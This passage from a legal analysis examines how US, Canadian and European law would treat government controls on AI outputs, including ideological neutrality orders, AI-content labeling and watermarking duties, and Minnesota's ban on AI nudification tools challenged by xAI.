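A government can also use filters to influence opinion. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the dogma the models should avoid. Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order mentions a model that changed the race of historical figures, as Gemini did. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

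The order governs what the government buys, so it does not directly forbid companies from selling a different model to the public. A buyer may normally specify what it wants, and an agency can reasonably refuse a model that inserts political opinions into the agency's letters. But in 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required funded groups fighting AIDS to adopt a policy against prostitution, holding that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the program it pays for.

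The constitutional risk therefore depends on how vendors comply. If a company can adjust a separate version for federal customers, the condition affects only the product the government buys. If a second version costs too much, the company may train its only model to satisfy the government, and the public will then use a model that reflects the government's preferences. A company that lost a contract because of what its public chatbot tells ordinary users would have a strong First Amendment claim.

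State officials have gone further. In July 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. He suggested that such answers might be deceptive under consumer-protection law. A ranking of presidents is an opinion, and an order to change it would be a very clear case of viewpoint discrimination. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". The practical danger is that a company will quietly change the answer to end the investigation before any court can rule.

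Canadian and European courts would also be suspicious of a law that dictated which political opinions chatbots express. A Canadian government would struggle to name a pressing objective for it, and the Strasbourg Court leaves states little room to restrict political speech. But European law is more tolerant of duties to be balanced. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the Strasbourg Court upheld the withdrawal of a television channel's license after repeated one-sided news coverage, because the rules were meant to protect pluralism and applied to all national broadcasters. A European state could argue that a similar duty should apply to a chatbot that millions of people consult about elections.

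Television is only a partial comparison. A regulator can watch a news bulletin and time how long each party speaks, but a chatbot gives a different answer to each user, and people disagree about what a neutral answer to a loaded question would be. A state that imposed such a duty would need a public standard that did not depend on whether the government of the day liked the answers.

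## Would a duty to label AI-generated content survive review?

A label leaves an AI-generated reply or picture in place and adds a fact about its origin. Courts therefore often see labeling as a milder alternative to a ban, as Germany's Constitutional Court did in a case about puffed-rice sweets. But a labeling duty also limits freedom of expression, because it requires people to say something they would have left out. The severity of that limit depends on who has to speak and about what.

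### Who has to speak

Lawmakers use "labeling" for three different duties. The first is for the company behind a chatbot to notify users that they are talking to an AI. The second is to put a visible label on synthetic pictures, recordings or text, meaning those that AI generated or altered. Depending on the law, this duty falls on the person who publishes the content or the platform that carries it. The third is to add a machine-readable mark, a signal that software can detect but people normally can't. The developer's system adds this mark automatically.

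| Duty | EU AI Act | Canada's Bill C-34 | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the user is talking to an AI | Developer | Chatbot company must reduce the risk that the chatbot poses as a human | Companion chatbot company |
| Visible label | Professional user of the AI | Social media company | Developer must offer one, and the user decides |
| Machine-readable mark | Developer | No express duty | Developer |

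### Article 50 of the AI Act

The European duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. A developer must design a chatbot so that people know it is an AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The developer must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 50*, anyone who uses AI professionally, such as an advertising agency, must visibly label deep fakes and some text that informs the public about matters of public interest. Someone who posts a fake video as a hobby has no duty to label it. The duty for text applies only if no human reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act*.

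The EU amended the Act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to begin marking outputs, according to Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI*, and that period has ended. Nobody has to mark content that was circulating before August 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes.

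*European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that independent experts drew up a voluntary code that companies can follow. The code generally requires developers who sign it to combine several layers of marking.

The European Commission (2026) set out the main exceptions in guidelines published on July 20. Developers need only use marking technology that is already available and feasible. Correcting grammar, translating a text or removing red eyes from a photograph does not require a mark, but summarizing the text or removing a person from the photograph does. Strictly technical output that stays inside a company can go unmarked. A mark must describe how the content was made, not who made it, so developers should not process information about the creator to mark content.

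The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made images, audio or video that resemble "existing" persons, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist. A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is therefore not a deep fake, but a realistic video of an invented flood could be. This reading suits the aim of preventing deception, since an invented flood can cause as much panic as a distorted picture of a real one. But it stretches the word so far that a company facing a fine over an invented person's face could argue that the statute did not make the duty foreseeable.

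If a work is evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, the publisher must still disclose the deep fake, but in a way that does not spoil the work. A filmmaker might disclose it in the opening credits instead of in a caption across an actor's face. The Commission interprets this exception strictly, so the full duty applies if the audience might be unsure whether something is satire, or if a work is informative as well as creative.

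That creates a difficulty for satire that imitates a news report, because the joke often depends on readers briefly wondering whether the report is real. An obvious caricature of a politician gets the lighter rule, although a full label would harm it less than it would harm the imitation report.

Barata Mir (2025) argues in *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems*, a paper published by a technology industry association, that transparency duties should be strictly necessary and take the least burdensome form. He would not require a chatbot notice where there is clearly no risk of deception. The industry has an interest in that conclusion, but a court applying the necessity test would also ask whether a less burdensome duty would be enough.

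### The Canadian bill and the California law

Section 37 of Bill C-34 requires social media companies to take adequate measures, as far as is reasonable, to label synthetic content that meets criteria in future regulations. Section 38 also requires them to follow any labeling measures those regulations prescribe. The regulator would consider how much synthetic content a company labels, how well it avoids mistakenly labeling authentic content, and whether identifying synthetic content is technically feasible. The duty does not cover private messages.

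Section 37 contains no exception for satire or art, and section 32(3), which protects users' expression, does not apply to it. The regulator must take freedom of expression into account when it makes regulations, so it could add exceptions later. A court would then review the regulations more than the bill.

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, applies to developers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden mark in each output, provide a free tool to detect it, and let users add a visible label. The legislature later delayed these duties until August 2, 2026, and required large platforms to show users the origin data in a file from January 2027. The law compels the developer to speak but leaves the visible label up to the user.

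### Compelled disclosures in the United States

American courts usually treat an order to add words as a content-based law, because it changes what the speaker says. The main exception comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer's advertisement told women injured by a contraceptive device that they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state may require "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the duty is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding such facts.

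*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limits that exception. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, five to four, that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

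Unlicensed clinics had to disclose that they had no license, a plain fact about themselves. The Court found this duty likely invalid even under *Zauderer*, because the state had shown only a hypothetical need for it and the burden was heavy. For example, a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed a 29-word notice in type at least as large, in as many as 13 languages.

*Zauderer* fits a notice that a chatbot is an AI, because the notice is short, true and about the company's own service. It is a poor fit for a label on a voter's synthetic video about the governor, because the voter is selling nothing. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court protected a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, although state law required her name on them. A labeling requirement is milder because it reveals no name, but it still makes a private citizen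 alter a political message.

### xAI's challenge and the climate ruling

The first major test of an AI disclosure law concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models, covering twelve topics such as sources, copyright and personal information. xAI argued that the law compelled its speech and put indirect pressure on its models' outputs.

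On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training disclosure law, in a decision quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He considered the required summary of training data commercial speech because it helps people choose between models. For example, a buyer might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. Bernal was inclined to think the information was factual and uncontroversial, but he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. He saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win its challenge, but did not find it likely.

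xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. It heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. An outside brief, *XAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026), urges the court to apply *Zauderer*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), another brief on the side of disclosure, argues that people need the information both as consumers and as citizens. The second half of that argument could backfire, because a disclosure that serves citizens more than buyers looks less like commercial speech.

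Nine days before the hearing, the same court ruled on two California climate laws that business groups had challenged. Stempel (2026), in *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws*, called the decision a partial victory for them. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains how the court divided the duties:

- **A company's own emissions**, and those from the energy it buys. The court applied intermediate scrutiny and let California require the reports.
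- **Emissions of suppliers and customers.** The court applied strict scrutiny because the data concerned other people's conduct. The duty probably failed because companies would have to collect the data from others or estimate it.
- **Reports on climate-related financial risk.** The court again applied strict scrutiny, and the duty probably failed because the reports required predictions and value judgments on a contested subject.

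These preliminary findings suggest how the court might sort AI labels. A developer that marks its own model's output resembles a company reporting its own emissions. A platform that labels a user's photograph makes a claim about someone else's conduct, often based on an estimate. A label such as "this video may mislead voters" would require a judgment much like those in the climate risk reports. The comparison with emissions reporting is imperfect, because a platform has better information than an industry average if it can read a developer's mark instead of guessing.

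The court also rejected California's argument that its climate laws prevented misleading speech, because the record did not show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled people. A state defending an AI label would need better evidence of deception than a few notorious fakes. LawAI, a research institute, warns that drafting choices in disclosure laws matter more than many policymakers assume.

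### Tobacco warnings in Canada

Canada's leading cases concern health warnings on cigarette packets. In *RJR-MacDonald* (1995), tobacco companies challenged a law that made them print the warnings without attributing them to the government, so smokers might have thought the companies were speaking for themselves. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the duty failed the minimal impairment test because the government had not shown why attributed warnings would work less well.

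Under the replacement law, regulations required warnings attributed to Health Canada to cover half of the packet's main faces, up from a third. The Court unanimously upheld this requirement in *JTI-Macdonald* (2007). It accepted evidence that larger warnings have more effect, and noted that the companies could still use the rest of the packet.

The cases suggest that an AI label's attribution can matter more than its size. If a platform wrongly adds "AI-generated" under an illustrator's picture, viewers may take the words as her own admission. Adding "Labeled by the platform under Canadian law" would show viewers whose statement it is, while barely hindering the government's aim.

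### Labels and anonymity in Europe

The Strasbourg Court reviewed a warning label in *Macatė v. Lithuania* (2023). A university had published a book of fairy tales, two of which featured same-sex couples. It stopped distributing the book for a year, then resumed with a label warning that the book could harm children under 14. The Court found that both measures aimed to keep children from information that presented same-sex relationships as equivalent to different-sex ones. It did not accept that aim as legitimate and held that the measures violated Article 10.

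The case confirms that a label can limit expression even if people can still buy the book. But the Lithuanian label expressed a judgment about a story, and states have more freedom to require factual labels, such as "made with AI" on a picture. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that health warnings covering 65 percent of the front and back of cigarette packets were proportionate.

European law also gives some protection to anonymity. In *Standard Verlagsgesellschaft v. Austria (No. 3)* (2021), Austrian courts had ordered a newspaper to reveal who had posted hostile comments about politicians on its website. The Strasbourg Court found a violation because the Austrian courts had not weighed the commenters' anonymity against the politicians' interests. A mark that carried a user's account number could create the same problem on a far larger scale. The Commission's instruction to leave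 the creator's identity out of the mark is therefore important to the AI Act's defense.

### What labels do to readers

Whether a duty to label passes the rational connection step depends on the legislature's aim. If the aim is to tell people where content came from, a visible label does that directly. The evidence for labels is weaker if the aim is to stop AI-generated messages from persuading people.

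In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-generated argument about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Almost 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

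A government would have to explain this result if it defended a label as protection against AI persuasion, but it could cite the same experiment if it wanted only to inform voters, because nearly everyone took in the information.

In two experiments with 4,976 people in the US and Britain, the label "AI-generated" made participants rate news headlines as less accurate and reduced their willingness to share them (Altay and Gilardi, 2024, *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*). The effect was about a third as large as that of the label "false", but it applied to true headlines as well as false ones, and to headlines that humans had written. Participants seemed to assume that AI had written the whole item without supervision.

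These results strengthen the case that labels serve the aim of making people cautious, but they also show that labels burden speech. A newspaper required to label an accurate headline because it was drafted with AI loses some of its readers' trust. The EU's exception for text under editorial control avoids much of that harm. A label that explained how much AI had contributed might also reduce it.

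Labels can also change how people see unlabeled content. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) studied this in *The Implied Truth Effect*, using fact-checkers' warnings instead of AI labels. With no warnings, participants were willing to share 29.8 percent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried warnings, participants were willing to share 16.1 percent of those with warnings and 36.2 percent of those without. If AI labels work the same way, a labeling system that misses many fakes could make the missed ones more convincing.

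A warning may not stop a fake video from influencing viewers, even when they believe the warning. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports experiments in which people watched fake videos of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing. Many participants still relied on the confession when they judged that person's guilt, even if they accepted that the video was fake. Labels are therefore a weak substitute for removing a fake that damages someone's reputation, though they may be enough for an image of an invented landscape.

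### How reliable are marks and detectors?

A platform can label only what it can identify. The most promising method is a watermark, a pattern that the model builds into its output. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023) describes one for text. Before the model picks each token, a secret rule divides its vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the model favors green ones. A reader notices nothing, but software that knows the rule can count the greens. If *T* is the number of tokens, *G* the number of green ones, and half the vocabulary is green each time, the test score is

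$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

An unmarked passage of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a passage contains 140, *z* is about 5.7, and the chance that an unmarked passage would contain that many is less than one in 100 million. A 20-token post with 14 green tokens has the same proportion, but about 6 percent of unmarked posts of that length would score at least as high. A watermark that provides excellent evidence about an essay can therefore be poor evidence about a one-line post.

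Watermarks need not make AI output worse. Google DeepMind tested its SynthID watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini replies in 2024 and found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked replies. This finding helps a government show that a duty to embed watermarks is a light burden on expression.

Watermarks are vulnerable to deliberate attack. In *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) queried watermarked models and worked out enough of the secret rules to remove or forge marks. Their attacks succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on average and cost under $50. A forged mark could make a person's true account of police violence look AI-generated. Developers also can't ensure that people who run an open model on their own computers leave its watermark on.

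Without a mark, a platform has to rely on a detector that guesses from style. Liang and colleagues (2023) ran seven early detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers, and on average the detectors wrongly classed about 61 percent as AI-generated. Newer tools do much better. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that one commercial detector had error rates near zero on longer passages. But even a low error rate produces many wrong labels when most posts are authentic, as it did with filters.

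A wrong label harms people by publicly casting doubt on their honesty, which a wrong refusal does not do. In 2024, photographers complained that Meta had put "Made with AI" on real photographs they had only retouched, and Meta changed the wording to "AI info". A court would therefore want users to have a quick way to contest a label.

### One labeling duty under the three tests

Suppose a legislature requires a visible "AI-generated" label on every realistic synthetic image, video or recording that anyone posts in public. If the user does not add the label, the platform must. The stated aim is to prevent deception, and there are no exceptions.

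The duty would probably fail in Canada as drafted. A court would find that it limits section 2(b) because it compels users and platforms to speak. Preventing deception is a pressing aim, and it is reasonable to think that labels help. At the minimal impairment stage, however, the government would have to explain why a parody needs the same label as a fake charity appeal, and why the label does not disclose that the state required it. The EU's lighter rule for satire would help a challenger because it shows that a legislature can write such an exception.

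Before the European Court of Human Rights, the state could easily defend the label on the charity appeal as a way to prevent crime. The label on the parody would be much harder to defend, because the Court examines restrictions on satire with particular care.

Alexy's formula gives the same pattern. Suppose ordinary deception is a moderate harm (2) and labels plausibly, but not certainly, prevent it (1/2). A label on an advertisement is a light interference (1), so the result is 1 and the duty stands. If a label ruins a joke about a minister and the court considers that a moderate interference (2), the result is 2 and the duty fails for that use.

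An American court would probably apply strict scrutiny to the duty on users who post political or artistic videos. The state would probably lose because it could pursue its aim by other means, such as supporting free detection tools. Disclaimers in election deepfake laws face a similar objection. The state could defend the duty for advertisements under *Zauderer* if the label were small. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit suspended a San Francisco rule that required health warnings to fill 20 percent of the space in soda advertisements, because the city's own evidence indicated that warnings half that size would be enough.

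Suppose the legislature redrafts the law. Developers must embed a mark that does not identify the user, and chatbots must disclose that they are AI unless that is obvious. Advertisers and other professional users must label realistic fakes that could deceive people, though satire needs only a discreet disclosure. Platforms must show any reliable mark they find, say that the law requires the label, and correct mistakes quickly.

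This version would probably survive review in Canada and Europe. In the United States, the chatbot notice and the developer's mark would have a good chance of surviving, but the platform duty's survival would be less certain after the climate ruling. A duty to label professional work other than advertising, such as a documentary, would still face strict scrutiny.

However, these exceptions also help people who want to deceive. A propagandist can call a fake a parody, and a fraudster will decline an optional label or strip out the mark. California lets users decide whether to add visible labels, which makes its law easier to defend than a duty on every user, but the people most likely to deceive are also the least likely to choose a label. If a state responds by requiring everyone to label, it will need evidence that the broader duty would actually catch these people.

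## Can the law forbid AI tools from making deceptive or sexual images of real people?

If a label cannot undo the harm of a convincing fake, a legislature may forbid people to share it, or forbid companies to supply the tool that makes it. American states have passed such laws mainly against fake videos of candidates and fake nudes. The election laws are harder to defend because they restrict political speech, and because a candidate can answer a lie in public, while someone whose classmate makes a fake nude of her cannot undo the harm that way.

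### California's two election laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign advertisement, in which an AI imitation of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom said manipulating a voice this way should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls, X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee challenged both laws. In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez ruled against both in August 2025, but on different grounds.

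The first law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. Mendez held that Section 230 barred the law because it would make platforms responsible for what their users posted. He did not decide whether the law also violated the First Amendment. The ruling gives little help to an AI company whose own model generates the video, since Section 230 covers only other people's content.

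The second law, AB 2839, applied to people who shared the content. It barred them from knowingly and maliciously distributing campaign material, in the 120 days before an election, that contained a realistic fake likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances. Anyone who received the material could sue. Mendez held that the law violated the First Amendment because it restricted political speech based on its content and California had less restrictive options, such as answering the fake publicly or relying on defamation law.

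AB 2839 allowed parody only with a disclaimer saying that someone had manipulated the material for satire or parody, in text at least as large as any other in the video. When Mendez first suspended most of the law in October 2024, he found that the disclaimer would have filled the screen of Kohls's video. The requirement therefore came close to a ban, although it was written as a disclosure rule.

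Manney (2026), in *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies*, reported in September that a judge had issued an injunction against Montana's deepfake law over concerns about viewpoint discrimination. Manney, who writes for the conservative opinion site PJ Media, complains that the legislature made criticism part of the offense. A law that forbids fakes damaging to a candidate but permits flattering ones favors one viewpoint, even if every fake it covers is false.

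Minnesota's election deepfake law remains in force. It covers fakes shared within 90 days before an election without the consent of the person shown, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026). The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, did not hold that the law was constitutional when it refused in February to suspend it; it refused because the state legislator challenging the law had waited 16 months to ask (Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026)).

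### Can the state punish a lie?

The American starting point is *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The Supreme Court struck down the federal law that made his lie a crime. Four justices held that the First Amendment contains no general exception for false statements. Justice Stephen Breyer, who reached the same result through proportionality review, noted that laws against lying usually require proof of a specific harm to someone, as fraud and defamation laws do.

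Breyer's point distinguishes false videos about candidates from fake nudes. The videos harm voters in general, and officials who may be running for office themselves would have to decide which ones were false. A fake nude harms one identifiable person, and deciding whether the picture is real rarely involves politics.

Twenty years earlier, in *R v Zundel* (1992), Canada's Supreme Court had struck down, by four to three, an old law against knowingly spreading false news that was likely to injure "a public interest". Prosecutors had used it to charge Ernst Zundel, who published a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Justice Beverley McLachlin held that section 2(b) of the Charter covers even deliberate lies, partly because judges cannot always tell a lie from an exaggeration that makes a serious point. The law dated back to a statute of 1275 that protected powerful nobles from rumors, and the government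 could not defend it with a modern purpose that Parliament had never had. She also thought "public interest" was so broad that the law might deter people from saying unpopular things.

A narrower election law would be more likely to survive review in Canada. Parliament had long banned certain false statements about candidates, but in 2018 it removed the requirement that the speaker know they were false. An Ontario court struck down the amended ban in 2021 because it could punish honest mistakes. A ban on knowingly faking a candidate's confession to a crime would avoid that defect and most of the vagueness that troubled McLachlin.

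Since 2018, French judges have been able to order platforms to stop the spread of false claims in the three months before a national election. The Constitutional Council upheld the law on the condition that it covers only claims that are plainly false and plainly likely to distort the vote, and not opinions, parodies or exaggerations. The European Court of Human Rights also looks closely at the facts of each case. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), it ruled for a man whom Ukraine had convicted for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper, which reported that the president, a candidate for re-election, was dead. The man had not made the forgery, and the Court was not convinced that he knew the story was false.

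A guest on MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) thought Minnesota's law on sexual images would be easier to defend than California's election law. That is probably right about the law's aim, but the means Minnesota chose are harder to defend.

### What Minnesota's nudification law covers

Minnesota's nudification law applies to whoever owns or controls the tool, whereas California punished people who shared a fake. Minnesota also bans advertising such a tool. The person in the image can recover up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages, and violators also face a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful use.

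The law takes its definition of an "intimate part" from the state's criminal law on sexual assault. As Techdirt points out, the definition includes the inner thigh as well as the breast, buttocks and genital area. It doesn't distinguish between men and women. xAI therefore argues that the law covers shirtless men and people in swimwear. According to Gizmodo, one of xAI's examples is an AI picture of Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois and Chris Christie, the former governor of New Jersey, as sumo wrestlers.

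The company also objects that the law has no "safe harbor" to protect a company that tried in good faith to prevent such images (Fortune, 2026). Suppose people in Minnesota try 100,000 times in a year to make a forbidden image, and a filter stops 99.9 percent of the attempts. The 100 images that get through could cost the company as much as $50 million in penalties. A court could impose much less, but a cautious company would probably block swimwear, medical pictures and anything else that might risk a penalty.

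The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in the lawsuit over Minnesota's nudify ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota, which often opposes restrictions on speech, had supported the bill in February (ACLU of Minnesota, 2026, *HF 1606*).

### The rulings so far

xAI sued five days before the law took effect and asked for emergency relief two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused it on July 31 because of the delay. When he also refused, on September 4, to suspend the law for the rest of the case, he reasoned that a company that really feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, and that the harm to the public tipped the balance "steeply in favor of the State", according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

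Frank called the constitutional issues complex and promised to consider them fully later. Days after his ruling, he refused xAI's request to suspend the law during its appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). By then, xAI had changed how Grok worked in Minnesota, according to Ticong (2026, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*).

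On October 2 the Eighth Circuit granted the request that Frank had refused, but it gave no reasons, Bot Mutiny reported. An appeals court normally considers, among other things, whether the company is likely to win, so the order may mean the judges saw merit in xAI's free-speech claim. They may also have thought a delay of under three months was excusable, unlike the 16-month delay in the election case.

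### The law that Minnesota successfully defended

The best guide to the First Amendment question is *State v. Casillas* (2020), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against sharing private sexual images without consent, often called a revenge-porn law. Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's passwords to get into her accounts, found a sexual video of her with another man, and sent it to dozens of people. He argued that the law violated the First Amendment, but the court held that it survived strict scrutiny, largely because the legislature had drafted it carefully.

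| | Revenge-porn law | Nudification law |
|---|---|---|
| Who is liable | The person who shares the image | Whoever owns or controls the tool |
| Consent of the person shown | Prevents liability | Makes no difference |
| State of mind | Must share intentionally, and know or have reason to know that there is no consent | Irrelevant |
| Sharing | Required | Not required |
| Exceptions | Include medical, news and other public-interest uses | Tools that require substantial skill from the user |
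| Penalty | Criminal | Civil |

xAI argues that the nudification law omits nearly everything that saved the earlier one. The comparison is damaging because Minnesota itself had relied on those features in court. The legislature also knew how to write them, since its election deepfake law requires both sharing and a lack of consent.

The *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, cites *Casillas* for the claim that sexual images shared without consent have no constitutional protection. That reads too much into the case. The Minnesota court applied strict scrutiny, which it would not have needed if the First Amendment did not protect the images at all. *Casillas* shows that a carefully limited ban can survive strict scrutiny, but it leaves open whether a broader ban can.

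The comparison with the revenge-porn law only partly favors xAI. That law could send people to prison, so the state had more reason to require proof of what defendants knew. The nudification law imposes only civil penalties, and it applies to businesses that can change their products.

### Why act at the tool?

Minnesota's main argument is that laws against sharing come too late. Three women told legislators that a man they had trusted for years had used AI to make sexual images of them and dozens of others. He made some of the images from a family photograph on one woman's private Facebook page. For weeks, she was afraid to leave her house. She testified that when she goes out to dinner, she looks around and wonders who knows that she is "one of them".

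The state says that the injury happens when the tool makes the image, whether or not the user shares it. The women's testimony gives this some support, because part of the harm was not knowing where the images were. But a person who never learns that an image exists does not suffer in that way, so the state has to argue that making the image still violates her privacy and dignity. That view is reasonable but harder to prove with evidence.

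The state's practical argument is stronger. Minnesota already punishes people who share sexual deepfakes. The federal Take It Down Act, passed in 2025, makes sharing them a crime and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Somebody has to find the image before either law can help, and a prosecutor has to find the person who shared it. According to material that the legislature received, more than half of victims do not know who shared the image. The state argues that these laws manage the harm instead of stopping it at its source.

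A single AI tool can also spread abuse quickly and on a large scale. According to an estimate that the Attorney General's Office cites, Grok generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days after a new editing feature appeared on X, including about 23,000 that seemed to show children. The estimate doesn't measure how many of these images Minnesota's law would forbid, because a tool can sexualize a picture without adding an intimate part.

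The state then argues that its law doesn't restrict lawful expression, because people can create it in other ways. It says an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop to depict a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state borrows this reasoning from a case about software that breaks the copy protection on DVDs. The court in that case thought a teacher who wanted to show film clips in class could use an ordinary DVD player instead.

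This works for most nude selfies, but a woman considering breast reconstruction may want to see how she might look afterwards, and she can't photograph that before the operation. Photoshop won't help her much either if she doesn't know how to use it. The exemption for skill also fits the law's aim badly, since a skilled user's fake can be just as realistic and humiliating as one that Grok makes in seconds. The best defense of the exemption is that skill takes time, so fewer people will make such images and each will make fewer of them.

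### Would the law survive in the United States?

Minnesota first argues that xAI has no free-speech claim. It says Grok Imagine is a tool, and any speech made with it is the users' rather than the company's. It adds that xAI cannot rely on its users' rights because their interests conflict: the company bans nudification, suspends the accounts of people who attempt it and has sued some of them. A similar argument succeeded against NetChoice in Ohio. The argument is less persuasive for Tewson's bikini picture, because a company that wants to offer such edits has the same interest as a customer who wants one.

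If xAI can bring the claim, the court has to choose a tier of scrutiny. It would have good reason to treat Minnesota's law as content-based, because the law applies only if the finished picture shows a particular thing, and the harm comes from what people see in it. The state says that its law regulates what a tool does, much as a law against lock picks regulates burglars' equipment. But a lock pick works on any door, and software that breaks DVD encryption works whatever the film is about.

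Some sexual images of real people are easy to restrict under any constitutional test. In 2002 the Supreme Court protected computer-generated sexual images that involved no actual child, but it did not extend that ruling to altered pictures of real children. In 2014 the Eighth Circuit upheld the conviction of a man who had put a real girl's face on a sexual picture of adults and sent it to her. The court applied strict scrutiny and found no less restrictive way to protect her.

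For images of adults, the outcome under strict scrutiny would depend on whether a less restrictive law would work as well. Minnesota compares its law with measures that apply only after someone has made an image, and it has a good case that those are less effective. But a state could also regulate the tools through a narrower law that bans apps that exist mainly to digitally undress people, requires general tools to take reasonable precautions, covers fewer body parts and allows images of consenting adults. Such a law would stop most of the same abuse. In its memorandum, the state does not explain why it would fail.

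Consent is the hardest part of a narrower law. If a tool asks users to tick a box confirming consent, many will answer falsely, and in one study fewer than half of "nudify" apps even asked. A company could compare a live image of the user's face with the photograph and allow only edits of the user's own body. That would permit Tewson's picture, but it would require collecting sensitive data. A state could reasonably let companies refuse such requests instead, but penalizing companies for granting them when the consent is real would be much harder to justify.

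The law would have a fair chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, because Minnesota would not have to choose the least restrictive measure. But the ban on edits that show a man's chest might still burden substantially more speech than necessary.

Minnesota may also win without defending every application of the law. Because xAI has challenged the law as a whole, it must show that the unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the constitutional ones. The company reported that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and made more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It gave no comparable figures for the lawful images the law would block. Minnesota has pointed to this gap, and under *Moody* that argument could be enough to defeat the challenge.

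A federal court has limited power to fix the law through interpretation, because state courts have final authority over what a state statute means. Minnesota has suggested asking the state supreme court to define "intimate part" if the term is unclear. A narrow definition might exclude images of shirtless governors, but the court probably could not add a consent exception that the legislature left out.

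### How a Canadian court might repair it

Canadian judges have more freedom to do this, as *R v Sharpe* (2001) shows. Robin Sharpe challenged Canada's ban on possessing child pornography. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban because such material can harm real children, but found that it also covered some private expression with little connection to that harm. The Court added two exceptions instead of striking down the whole ban. People may keep written or visual material that they made alone and hold only for themselves, such as a diary or a drawing. They may also keep private recordings of lawful sexual activity in which they took part, if everyone in them consented.

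Under the Oakes test, a Canadian copy of Minnesota's law would pass the early steps easily, since protecting people from fake nudes is a pressing aim and blocking the tool clearly serves it. At the minimal impairment step, the government would struggle to explain why the law applies even when the person pictured consents. A court could then keep the law but read in an exception for adults who alter pictures of themselves.

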